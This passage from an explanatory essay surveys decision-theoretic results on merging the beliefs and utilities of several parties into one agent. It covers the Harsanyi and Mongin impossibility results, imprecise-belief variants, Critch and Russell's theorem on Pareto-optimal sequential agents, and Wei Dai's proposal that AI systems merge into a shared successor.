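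Keeping the whole range means the siblings don't have to decide how much weight each forecast deserves. It also solves the timing problem with linear pooling. In the well example, suppose a manager keeps every average of the siblings' beliefs, which range from 0.5 to 0.9. Updating each average on the new survey gives a range of 0.8 to 0.973. Waiting for the siblings to update and then taking every average gives the same range. But the well is worth drilling only above 0.9, so the manager can no longer tell from the range whether to drill.

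Alon and Gayer give a maxmin version in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016). They assume each party has one probability distribution, and they treat the disagreement between parties as a source of uncertainty for society. One of their two conditions applies the Pareto principle to lotteries, and the other is the condition on likelihoods described earlier. Both hold exactly when the merged agent's utility is a weighted average of the parties' utilities and its set of probability distributions contains only weighted averages of theirs. The merged agent is therefore never more uncertain than the disagreement justifies. Li says that Alon and Gayer need a further axiom, which favours caution, to make the set include every such average.

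Li derives the whole range from a single condition. The merged agent must prefer act f to act g if, under some reasonable belief, g is worse for every party than f is under any reasonable belief. Suppose the reasonable probabilities of a dry summer run from 0.4 to 0.7. Barley is always worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob. At a probability of 0.55, wheat is worth 0.55 to Ann and 0.45 to Bob. Li's condition therefore requires the manager to plant barley, even though both siblings prefer wheat by their own beliefs.

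### The costs of indecision and caution

A Bewley manager that can't rank the crops still has to plant one. Danan and colleagues show that any reasonably consistent way of completing its ranking amounts to choosing a degree of caution. The manager values each act at

α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from act to act. Maxmin is the case where α is always 1. Choosing a single probability from the set is another special case. For the manager who gives Ann three quarters of the weight, wheat is worth 0.60 − 0.15α and barley 0.575. If α is the same for every act, the manager plants wheat only when α is below one sixth. The siblings have avoided an argument about the probability of a dry summer, but now they have to agree on α, which decides the same question.

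If the manager leaves its ranking incomplete, it can end up with an option it knows is worse. It might swap wheat seed for barley seed, since it doesn't prefer either, and later swap the barley for slightly poorer wheat seed for the same reason. Each swap is acceptable by itself, but the manager prefers the original wheat seed to the poorer one. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up, but its choices then depend on its history as well as its options.

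Maxmin always gives a ranking, but it can be wasteful. Suppose the manager accepts any probability of a dry summer from 0.2 to 0.8, and someone offers it either a prize if the summer is dry or a known 0.25 chance of the same prize. The bet on a dry summer has, at worst, a 0.2 chance of winning, so the manager takes the known chance. It does the same when offered the same choice with a bet on a wet summer. It then expects half a prize on average, whereas the two bets together would have brought exactly one prize for certain. A manager who considered both offers together would take both bets, but real offers rarely come at the same time.

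### Beliefs that are plausible to different degrees

A Bewley agent treats every probability distribution as either plausible or not, which is crude. Nakamura studies agents who find some distributions more plausible than others. Such an agent has an *allowance* for each distribution, which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. It considers act f at least as good as act g if, under every distribution, f's expected utility falls short of g's by no more than that distribution's allowance. Any shortfall under one of the most plausible distributions therefore rules this out.

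This flexibility might seem to make merging easier. Suppose Ann finds 0.7 the most plausible probability of a dry summer, and her allowance for any other probability p is 10 × (p − 0.7)². Bob's allowance is 10 × (p − 0.6)². Neither rules out any probability completely, and their opinions are close. The natural compromise is a manager who finds 0.65 most plausible.

To test it, compare a plan that brings a good harvest only if the summer is dry with a plan that brings one with a known chance of 0.675. The birds fare the same under both, so Bob is indifferent. Ann's comparison is as follows:

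| Probability of a dry summer | Advantage of the first plan | Ann's allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.65 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.075 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.400 | 0.225 |

The sum isn't negative at any probability, so Ann finds the first plan at least as good. But that plan falls short at 0.65, where the manager has no allowance, so the manager can't agree. Plans with smaller stakes rule out compromises closer to 0.7, and bets on a wet summer rule out anything above it. So if Ann has any weight, only 0.7 can be most plausible for the manager. The same reasoning leaves only 0.6 if Bob has any weight.

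Nakamura's general proof works the same way. If the merged agent's allowance for some distribution is smaller than a party's allowance multiplied by that party's weight, a standard theorem about separating convex sets shows that there is a pair of acts like these two plans. The party accepts the first act, everyone else is indifferent, and the merged agent can't accept it. Every distribution that the merged agent finds most plausible must therefore be most plausible for all the parties with positive weight. If the parties have no such distribution in common, at least one of them must get zero weight, however similar their opinions are.

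The argument doesn't rely on spurious unanimity, because Bob has no stake in the harvest and so has no reasons that could conflict with Ann's. Nakamura shows that two weaker principles have the same consequence: the merged agent follows unanimous preferences between certain outcomes, and it defers to each party on choices that matter only to that party. The impossibility therefore also applies to people who reject the siblings' agreement on wheat but want each sibling to decide matters that concern only that sibling.

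The violation in the example is small, however. The manager refuses Ann a plan that falls short by 0.025 times her weight. As with definite beliefs, parties who nearly agree can probably accept a merger that isn't exact.

Agents with graded beliefs also have their own defect, which is that their preferences need not be transitive. Ann tolerates a shortfall of 0.025 at a probability of 0.65, so she might accept each of two exchanges with that shortfall, but together they fall short by 0.05, which is more than she tolerates. Nakamura proves that such preferences are transitive only if they are plain Bewley preferences. It is an open question whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would permit a merger. Limiting the principle to common tastes doesn't work well here, because the size of an allowance depends on the scale of the agent's utilities.

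### When the parties reserve judgment

Parties with vague beliefs often can't say which of two acts is better. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura argue in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that the merged agent should also respect this indecision. Under their *Pareto\** principle, if no party considers act f at least as good as act g, the merged agent mustn't either.

Their example of two politicians shows the problem. A reform gives the first politician a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second the reverse. The status quo gives both zero. Both accept any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8, so the reform's expected utility ranges from −50 to 10 for each of them, and neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under Pareto\*, the merged agent can't either. But with equal weights the reform is worth −20 in both states,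 so the merged agent has to prefer the status quo whatever it believes.

The politicians' agreement is spurious because the first is thinking of the high probabilities of state A and the second of the low ones. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes differ enough, a merged agent that satisfies Pareto\* can give weight to the tastes of two or more parties only if those parties share one precise probability distribution. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, by contrast, vague parties with identical sets of probabilities are the easiest to merge.

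This seems a better argument against Pareto\* than against merging. A party who withholds judgment hasn't asked the merged agent to do anything, so the merged agent can reach a conclusion without overriding them.

The principle is more plausible when it covers only common-taste acts. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of A is at least 0.7. The first politician accepts probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and is undecided. The second accepts 0.2 to 0.3 and rejects the reform. Danan and colleagues' condition would let the merged agent adopt 0.8 as its only belief and carry out the reform, which neither politician supports. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents this. For every pair of beliefs, one from each politician's set, the merged agent must accept some weighted average of the two. The pair 0.3 and 0.6 therefore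 requires it to accept at least one probability in that range, which is below the 0.7 needed for the reform.

It follows that the merged agent must accept every probability that all the parties accept. For Ann's range of 0.5 to 0.8 and Bob's of 0.4 to 0.6, the full Pareto principle kept the manager's beliefs inside the overlap. Adding this condition makes the manager's range exactly 0.5 to 0.6, so it can no longer settle on a single probability such as 0.55. If two acts have common tastes and neither sibling can compare them, the manager must not rank them either, so it can't always have a complete ranking. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a similar result for parties who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes.

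### Merging cautious parties

Maxmin parties always have a ranking, but merging them into a maxmin agent fails even when they share the same set of beliefs. Suppose both siblings accept probabilities of a dry summer from 0.4 to 0.7 and judge every plan by whichever probability makes it worst for them. Wheat pleases only Ann in a dry summer and only Bob in a wet one, so it is worth 0.4 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob. Both would rather have a plan that offers a known 0.45 chance of a good harvest, which Ann wants, and a known 0.35 chance of thriving birds, which Bob wants. But a merged agent that weights them equally prefers wheat, because wheat is worth 0.5 in either summer and the other plan only 0.4. It disagrees with both siblings because Ann values wheat as if the probability of a dry summer were 0.4, while Bob values it as if that probability were 0.7.

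The manager in this example has to violate either the Pareto principle or *statewise dominance*, which requires it to prefer an act whose outcome it ranks higher in every state. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) shows that the conflict is general. The result covers agents who have complete and transitive preferences, respect statewise dominance and maximise expected utility when the probabilities are known. These include maxmin agents, as long as they rule out no state. If the parties' tastes differ enough, a merged agent of this kind can satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities.

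A table of utilities, with a row for each state and a column for each party, shows why. Under the Pareto principle, the merged agent's ranking depends only on how each party values its own column. Under statewise dominance, it depends only on the total for each row, which by Harsanyi's theorem is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Both methods must give the same ranking of all possible tables. Zuber proves that this happens only if each party also values its column by a weighted sum and all parties put the same weights on the states, which means they share the same probabilities.

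The obstacle again comes from combining different tastes. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, considers maxmin experts who all share the decision maker's utilities, and in that case a merger exists. If the decision maker's value for an act may depend only on the experts' values for it, one type of rule respects their unanimous preferences. The decision maker keeps a set of possible weightings of the experts and judges each act by the weighting that gives it the lowest value.

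### Giving up some dominance

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, weaken both principles at once. Their merged agent must prefer an act only if every party prefers it and its outcome is also better in every state by the merged agent's own ranking. The parties all maximise expected utility. If the merged agent's preferences are otherwise well behaved, it values each act at

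γ × (weighted average of the parties' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the merged agent's own expected utility)

for some γ between 0 and 1. The first part uses each party's own beliefs, and the second uses a single belief that belongs to the merged agent. A merged agent with γ = 1 follows every shared preference, and one with γ = 0 always respects dominance. If the parties' beliefs differ, an agent in between sometimes violates each principle.

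Ceron and Vergopoulos apply the rule to the duel, with each man 85 per cent sure of winning, and to a father with two children. He can pay for three years of university for each child, or for eight years for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child wants as many years as possible but thinks it has only a one-third chance of doing better, so both prefer three years each. Yet the eight-year plan provides more education in total whoever wins. The table adds the siblings' crops, with equal weights throughout:

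| Choice | Average by the parties' own beliefs | Merged agent's own value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel or no duel | 0.1 or 0 | −2 or 0 | No duel if γ is below 20/21 |
| Eight years for one child or three for each | 2.67 or 3 | 4 or 3 | Three for each if γ is above 3/4 |
| Wheat or barley | 0.65 or 0.55 | 0.50 or 0.55 | Wheat if γ is above 1/3 |

A merged agent with γ between 3/4 and 20/21 forbids the duel and sends both children to university, which many people would find sensible, and it also plants wheat. But the axioms don't determine γ. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest interpreting γ as a measure of how paternalistic the merged agent is.

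The agent's flexibility also leads it to make choices that it knows it will want to reverse. When it plants wheat, it knows that it will wish it had planted barley once it learns what the summer will be like, because it values barley more whether the summer is dry or wet. If it can still switch crops then for a small fee, it will pay the fee. The siblings then get barley after also paying for the wheat.

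## A merged agent that judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs

Most of the repairs so far weaken the Pareto principle. Ann and Bob could instead keep the whole principle and drop the requirement that their manager have beliefs of its own. This manager works out each crop's expected utility for Ann using Ann's forecast and for Bob using Bob's, then adds the two with positive weights. If both siblings prefer an act, both terms are higher for it, so the manager prefers it too. With equal weights, wheat again scores 0.65 and barley 0.55, so the manager plants wheat.

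### A utility that depends on the state

As Mongin showed in 1998, his impossibility theorem no longer applies if an outcome's utility can vary with the state. Take the siblings' utilities for an outcome, multiply each by the probability that sibling gives to the state, and add them with a weight of one half each. The manager's values are then:

| | Good harvest | Thriving birds |
|---|---|---|
| Dry summer | 0.35 | 0.20 |
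| Wet summer | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Wheat brings a good harvest if the summer is dry and thriving birds if it is wet, so wheat is worth 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, as before. The first step of Mongin's proof also shows that weighted sums like this are the only solution.

A single agent could have these values if it cared more about the harvest in a dry summer and more about the birds in a wet one. Such utilities are often reasonable. Economists who study insurance use them because money may be worth more to people when they are alive than when they are dead. But a dry summer doesn't make a good harvest better for Ann. The manager values the harvest more in a dry summer only because Ann thinks a dry summer is likely, so her belief has become part of what the manager seems to want.

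This makes it impossible to say what the manager believes. We usually infer beliefs from bets, on the assumption that the prize is worth the same whether the bet is on a dry summer or a wet one. This manager would rather bet on a dry summer if the prize is a good harvest, and on a wet summer if the prize is thriving birds. We can split its values into probabilities and utilities in many ways, including these two:

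| Probability of a dry summer | Harvest if dry | Birds if dry | Harvest if wet | Birds if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Multiplying each utility by the probability of its state gives the same four values in both rows, so the manager makes the same choices in both. Any other probability strictly between zero and one would also work if we rescaled the utilities to match. Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox", because an agent whose probabilities could be almost anything no longer has beliefs in the usual sense.

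Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a way to recover the probabilities in 1983. We also ask the agent how it would rank acts if it held some stated probabilities, and compare the answers with its actual ranking. Mongin shows that the impossibility then returns if the Pareto principle applies to both rankings. Suppose everyone imagines an even chance of a dry summer. Beliefs now coincide, so by Harsanyi's theorem the manager's utility in each state is b1 × u1 + b2 × u2. In the actual ranking, its probability for a state times this utility must equal a1 × p1 × u1 + a2 × p2 × u2. Since Ann and Bob want different things, the terms must match separately:

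b1 × p0(s) = a1 × p1(s) and b2 × p0(s) = a2 × p2(s)

If both siblings count, the manager's probabilities must be proportional to Ann's and also to Bob's, which is impossible because theirs differ.

In general, this result holds only for events in which the parties' tastes are independent in every state. Mongin also doubts that people can always make sense of the question about imagined beliefs. The siblings could decline to ask it. They want a manager who makes acceptable choices, and they can consult their own forecasts if they need a probability. How the manager behaves as it learns about the world matters more to them.

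### Why the weights have to move

The manager at the end of the last section planted wheat, then paid to switch to barley once it knew what the summer would be like. It switched because it went back to equal weights as soon as the siblings' forecasts no longer mattered.

A manager that keeps to the first table avoids this. If it learns that the summer will be dry, only the top row matters, and wheat is worth 0.35 against 0.31 for barley. If it learns that the summer will be wet, wheat is worth 0.30 against 0.24. It still chooses wheat in both cases, but the weights it gives to Ann's and Bob's utilities change. In a dry summer it weighs Ann's utility against Bob's by 7 to 4, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to a dry summer. In a wet summer the ratio is 1 to 2.

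Critch worked out what this means for an agent that makes a long series of decisions and observes the world between them in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017). He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed the result further in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017). They were thinking of people, companies or countries that jointly build a machine to act for them.

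### Dividing a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the problem with two people, here called Ann and Bob, who own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it equally between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

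Suppose they tell the robot to give Ann the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

which is better than the 20 they would get by sharing. Neither would have had any reason to mention the colour if they had agreed about it.

No robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can do as well for both. Let Ann's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Ann everything is worth 30r, sharing is worth 20, and giving Bob everything is worth 30(1 − r). The robot therefore always gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, shares it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Ann if r is above 2/3.

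When r is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between sharing and giving Bob everything, so it could use the colour to break the tie. But Ann would never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. Bob is in the same position when r is 2/3. Whatever the weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

### The theorem and its proof

A *policy* specifies what the merged agent will do after every possible series of observations and actions. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by their own beliefs. The parties may disagree about how the world works and what the agent's sensors will show, but they must agree on which actions and observations are possible and how many steps there are.

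The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are nonnegative weights w1 and w2, adding up to one, such that after every history the agent chooses an action that maximises

w1 × P1 × E1 + w2 × P2 × E2

Here P1 is the probability that the first party's original beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took. E1 is the first party's expected utility, by its own updated beliefs, if the agent takes the action and follows the policy afterwards. P2 and E2 are the same quantities for the second party.

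The proof starts from the fact that the agent can mix two policies by choosing between them at random at the start. So if we plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis, the points fill a convex region. A policy is Pareto optimal if its point lies on the upper right edge, and every point on that edge maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. This proves that starting weights exist.

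To see what happens to the weights later, Critch combines the parties' outlooks into one imaginary decision problem. It starts with the flip of a biased coin that the agent never sees, which lands on Ann's side with probability w1 and on Bob's with probability w2. If it lands on Ann's side, the world works as she believes and the agent's goal is her utility. Otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility apply.

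The expected utility of any policy in this imaginary problem is w1 times Ann's expected utility plus w2 times Bob's. So a policy is Pareto optimal for the siblings exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent facing that problem. This agent uses its observations to update its belief about the coin, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the coin landed on Ann's side is proportional to w1 × P1. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which gives the formula in the theorem.

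If the parties hold the same beliefs, P1 always equals P2, the weights stay fixed, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Otherwise the agent gives more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better. The updated linear pool in the well example also favored the better predictor, but only when forming beliefs, whereas here that party's wishes get more weight too.

Critch notes that the agent behaves as if evidence about the world could show whose values are correct. Many philosophers would call this a mistake, and it doesn't follow from anything Ann or Bob believes. The coin is only a way to find policies for which no alternative would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

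### How quickly the weights move

Suppose the siblings start with equal weights, and the robot sees a red cake. Ann gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so her weight is now nine times his. If both think the colours of successive cakes are independent, the weights change as follows:

| Red cakes in a row | Probability by Ann's beliefs | Probability by Bob's beliefs | Ann's weight to Bob's |
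|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 729 to 1 |

A green cake after three red ones would bring the ratio back to 81 to 1. The starting weights soon matter little. If Bob had started with nine times Ann's weight, her weight would still be 81 times his after three red cakes.

Milder disagreements take longer but end the same way. Suppose Ann gives red a probability of 0.55 each time, Bob gives it 0.45, and 55 out of every 100 cakes are red. After 100 cakes, Ann's weight is about seven times Bob's. After 1,000, it is about 500 million times his.

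Neither sibling expects to lose influence. Before the first cake, Ann thinks she will probably end up with 90 per cent of the weight, with a small chance of getting only 10 per cent, so on average she expects 82 per cent. Bob also expects 82 per cent for himself.

Economists had found the same pattern in markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) considers traders with fixed but different beliefs about a repeated random event. In its main example, whenever the event happens, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. A statistician comparing the traders' theories would update the odds between them by the same ratio. Over time, the share of wealth held by the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth approaches 100 per cent, and market prices come to reflect any errors in that trader's beliefs.

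In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine whose consumption shrinks to zero. The result can fail when markets are incomplete, so that people can't trade on everything they disagree about. So the shifting weights in Critch's agent come from pursuing Pareto optimality for people who disagree and can bet on their disagreements, not from the way the agent is built.

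### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake, and it always knows its position. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes where the agent intends. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that on each move the agent has a 0.2 chance of slipping to a different neighbouring square.

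Desai and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy using 331 possible divisions of the weight between the parties. They then ran the agent on ice where moves never slipped. It first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. By the ninth frame, eight moves in a row had succeeded, and the agent turned and went to goal 1. The first party had given eight straight successes a probability of 1 and the second party 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first party's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

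When the ice was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had given slipping a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero permanently. The agent went to goal 2.

The researchers also examined when the losing party would realise it was losing, since it might then want to end the cooperation. At each point along the agent's path, they averaged 100 simulations of the rest of the journey under the losing party's beliefs. On the firm ice, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, and then fell sharply. Until then it could still hope for a slip, which it believed had a one in five chance at each move, and which would have given it all the weight. On the slippery ice, the first party lost hope after a single move.

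These runs illustrate the theorem in one small setting, with two paths reported in detail. They show that a losing party can remain optimistic until shortly before the agent abandons that party's goal, but they can't show whether real parties would accept that.

### What the bet costs

The cake bet is a clear case of spurious unanimity. Ann prefers it to sharing only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. No single probability of red would make both prefer the bet, so it fails the no-betting test. The bet also wastes utility, because one sibling gets 30 and the other gets nothing whatever the colour, while sharing gives them 40 in total. Their expected utilities from the bet add up to 54 only because each thinks the other is wrong about the chance of red.

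An agent that satisfies the full Pareto principle can't refuse such bets. With equal weights, it would also arrange the duel.

The siblings could reply that it is their cake and they may gamble with it if they like. If the robot always shared the cake, that might not help them anyway, because they could agree beforehand to stake their halves on the colour, and the winner would still get everything. This is a fair reply for a cake, but the merged agent may control things that the parties couldn't stake themselves, such as how it will treat each of them in the future.

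Smaller disagreements don't always lead to a bet. If Ann gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, a robot with equal starting weights would share the first cake whatever its colour, because it gives everything to one sibling only when that sibling has more than twice the other's weight. But two red cakes in a row would raise the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's to 2.25 to 1, and Ann would get all of the second cake.

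The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees after taking them into account. Critch calls this assumption critical. If Bob had seen something Ann hadn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him, and might give up some of her weight in return. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he doubts that people ever fully know where they disagree, because longer discussion tends to uncover a misunderstanding or a difference in information. If he is right, many of the bets a real merged agent settled would rest on confusions the parties could have cleared up.

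### Starting weights and honest reports

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. An agent that serves Ann and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal by Critch's definition, but Bob would never agree to build it. Even equal weights can leave a party worse off than a simple split. Suppose Ann gives red a probability of only 0.6, while Bob still gives it 0.1. With equal weights, the robot again gives the whole cake to the sibling who expected its colour. Bob expects 27 from this policy, but Ann expects only 18, so she would rather split the cake.

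The siblings can fix this by raising Ann's starting weight to 9/17, or about 0.53. After a green cake, the robot is then indifferent between sharing and giving Bob everything. If it tosses a coin to decide, Ann expects 22 and Bob 22.5. Both expect more than they would from sharing, but the weights alone don't guarantee this, because the robot could break the tie differently. Critch lists this as an open problem for using the theorem in a negotiation.

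Ann could also lie. With equal weights, if she says that her probability of red is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the robot will share a green cake and still give her all of a red one. By her true beliefs, she then expects 26 instead of 18, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Critch warns that the parties may misreport their beliefs and exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement. The robot in the example cannot prevent this, because it takes their stated beliefs as given.

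### Regret and renegotiation

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has good reason to regret the bet. If he asks for half, granting his request would lower Ann's utility by 10 and raise his by 20. But a robot that granted such requests would share every cake, and then neither sibling could have expected a utility of 27.

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, discusses a similar story by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, so she tosses a coin to decide fairly who gets it. The loser points out that she preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss it again. She replies, "You had your chance!" If she had agreed, his overall chance of winning would have been 3/4. Hayashi concludes that a group's judgments can't always ignore things that could have happened but didn't.

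He also thinks there should be some reason to carry out a plan now, beyond everyone having once agreed to it. The mother has such a reason, since both children had an equal chance and knew it. The reason is weaker in Bob's case, because he accepted the bet on a belief that now looks mistaken, and the only reason to favour Ann is that she was better at predicting the colour of a cake.

In a long partnership, Bob may lose many small bets like this. Critch told Filan that the weight of a party with very inaccurate beliefs would go "down and down and down", because the agent settles a little bet at every step. Filan compared this with the stock market, where people accept that better-informed traders will profit at their expense. But he noted that an ordinary investor can avoid picking stocks by buying a share of the whole market. Bob could similarly protect himself by stating Ann's probabilities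 as his own, which would keep the weights fixed, but the agent would then judge what is good for him by beliefs he doesn't hold.

### Why Critch wants Pareto optimality

Critch doesn't recommend building agents this way. He told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires, not what anyone ought to do, and that it is "simultaneously a negative result". He worries that someone might just use the formula. Everyone would agree to the plan because it looked good by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would end up badly off.

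Critch cares about Pareto optimality because he wants the parties to cooperate. Each party has a fallback, which is whatever it would do if the negotiation failed, and the others may not know how good that fallback is. If a plan could be better for one party without being worse for the other, it may needlessly leave the first party worse off than its fallback, and that party may walk away. Critch fears that countries or companies that can't agree on a shared AI system will fight over the technology instead. He sees a trade-off between making cooperation attractive and being fair to people who started with mistaken beliefs, and says he doesn't know how to balance the two. He would like the parties to share information first, so that they start on more equal terms.

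His argument works until the parties sign. Suppose Ann and Bob could each get 25 by walking away. They wouldn't build a robot that shares the cake, because it offers each of them only 20, but they would build one that settles the bet, because each expects 27. Once the cake turns out to be red, though, Bob expects nothing from the robot and would rather have his 25. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. If Bob can still leave at that point, Ann can't count on her 27 when she signs. The siblings could forbid the robot to leave either of them without cake, but then it would always have to share, and each would get only 20, which neither would accept.

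## Which beliefs a merged AI successor should hold

A party can leave a joint agent only if it still exists and still owns something. Two AI systems could give up that option by building a successor, handing it everything they own and shutting down. Neither could renegotiate afterwards, so they would have to agree on the successor's beliefs before building it.

### The proposal to merge

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, the programmer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then keep watching managers who may not act in their interest. Dai argued that AI systems could avoid this ongoing monitoring by building a third system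 to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Each would only need to check once, during construction, that the new system did this. He thought that any society of AI systems might eventually merge into one.

The message is almost entirely about utilities, but according to a closing note for "nit-picking decision theorists", the successor would also use a linear combination of the original priors. The successor would therefore be the same kind of agent as the manager who averages Ann's and Bob's forecasts and plants barley.

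Dai described the problem less than two months later in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). Two AI systems, here called Alpha and Beta, find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 to either system if spent elsewhere. Each values the contents at 3. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

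Alpha or Beta, guessing alone: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2

A successor with the average of their priors: 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2

Alpha and Beta can foresee that the successor would try neither combination, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two rational systems might agree only to a successor that is irrational by the usual standard, and that we shouldn't expect AI systems to meet that standard.

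But the successor's decision looks sensible if each system would keep only what its own guess won. No single set of probabilities lets both systems gain, because each combination would need a probability above 2/3 and at most one can be right. Together the two guesses can bring in no more than 3, while the two dollars are worth 4 elsewhere. The systems' unanimity is therefore spurious again, and it fails the no-betting test. The example shows that the systems may not consent to the merger, but it doesn't show that the successor would judge badly.

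Dai's message also describes an obstacle to merging that is unrelated to beliefs. One system wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. A successor that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the system with the harder goal would refuse to merge. They can avoid this by tossing a coin and building a successor with only the winner's goal.

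In the case of the safe, a coin toss doesn't make the merger worthwhile for Alpha. If Alpha won the toss, the successor would spend one dollar on Alpha's combination and the other elsewhere, which Alpha values at 2.7 + 2 = 4.7. A 50% chance of that is worth 2.35 to Alpha, less than the 2.7 it can expect without merging.

### When the systems have seen different evidence

Alpha and Beta may disagree only because they have different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that this kind of disagreement can't persist between agents who update by Bayes' rule if they have a *common prior* and their current opinions are *common knowledge*. A common prior means that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson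 call it a robust result that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alpha gives some event E probability a and Beta gives it b. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between them. Whatever private information Alpha has beyond M, its probability for E must be a, or else a would not be common knowledge. Averaging over all the private information Alpha might have therefore gives a as the probability of E given M. The same argument for Beta gives b. Because the systems share a prior, E has only one probability given M, so a equals b.

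The theorem guarantees agreement, but not that the agreed opinion uses all the evidence. Suppose Alpha and Beta each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Each gives a match a probability of 0.5 whatever its own coin shows. Their opinions agree and can be common knowledge, yet comparing the coins would settle the question. In the well example, exchanging opinions would have been enough, because a probability of 0.8 revealed a positive survey. That example fits the remark in Cowen and Hanson's paper, quoted by Econlib (2015), that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Two systems that plan to merge should exchange their data as well as their conclusions.

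It is less clear that AI systems could meet Aumann's premises. Critch told Filan that people don't come close, and that on a scale where the theorem requires a 1, they might reach 0.3. His example is two people who debate whether people need privacy from AI systems. They narrow the question to a prediction about whether people will be distressed, and still disagree. But one may count a racing mind as distress while the other does not, so neither really knows what the other believes. Two AI systems from different developers could have the same trouble, because nothing guarantees that they sort things into the same categories.

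The premises must also be common knowledge. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual arguments for Aumann's assumptions show, at most, that they are true, not that everyone knows they are true. So Alpha and Beta could share a prior and still disagree if neither was sure the other shared it.

Inspection might help, since one program can sometimes read another. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses games between programs that can see each other's source code and simulate each other. A system that can simulate another doesn't have to rely on the other's reports of how it will behave. But knowing a large neural network's code isn't enough to know its beliefs, because the network contains no list of probabilities. An inspector would have to infer those probabilities from how the system answers and acts.

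Dai hoped to avoid inspecting the original systems because he thought it would be much easier to check a new system during construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. Checking only the new system works if the originals just have to agree on a goal, but it isn't enough when their beliefs differ. Alpha can confirm that the successor averages the two priors it was given without knowing whether Beta really holds the prior it supplied.

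Beta can check Alpha's data more easily than Alpha's beliefs, because it can repeat the measurements or compare the records with other sources, although Alpha may still leave out records that don't suit it. Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know each other's beliefs, and suggest that future work should design ways for them to learn those beliefs.

### When the systems have different priors

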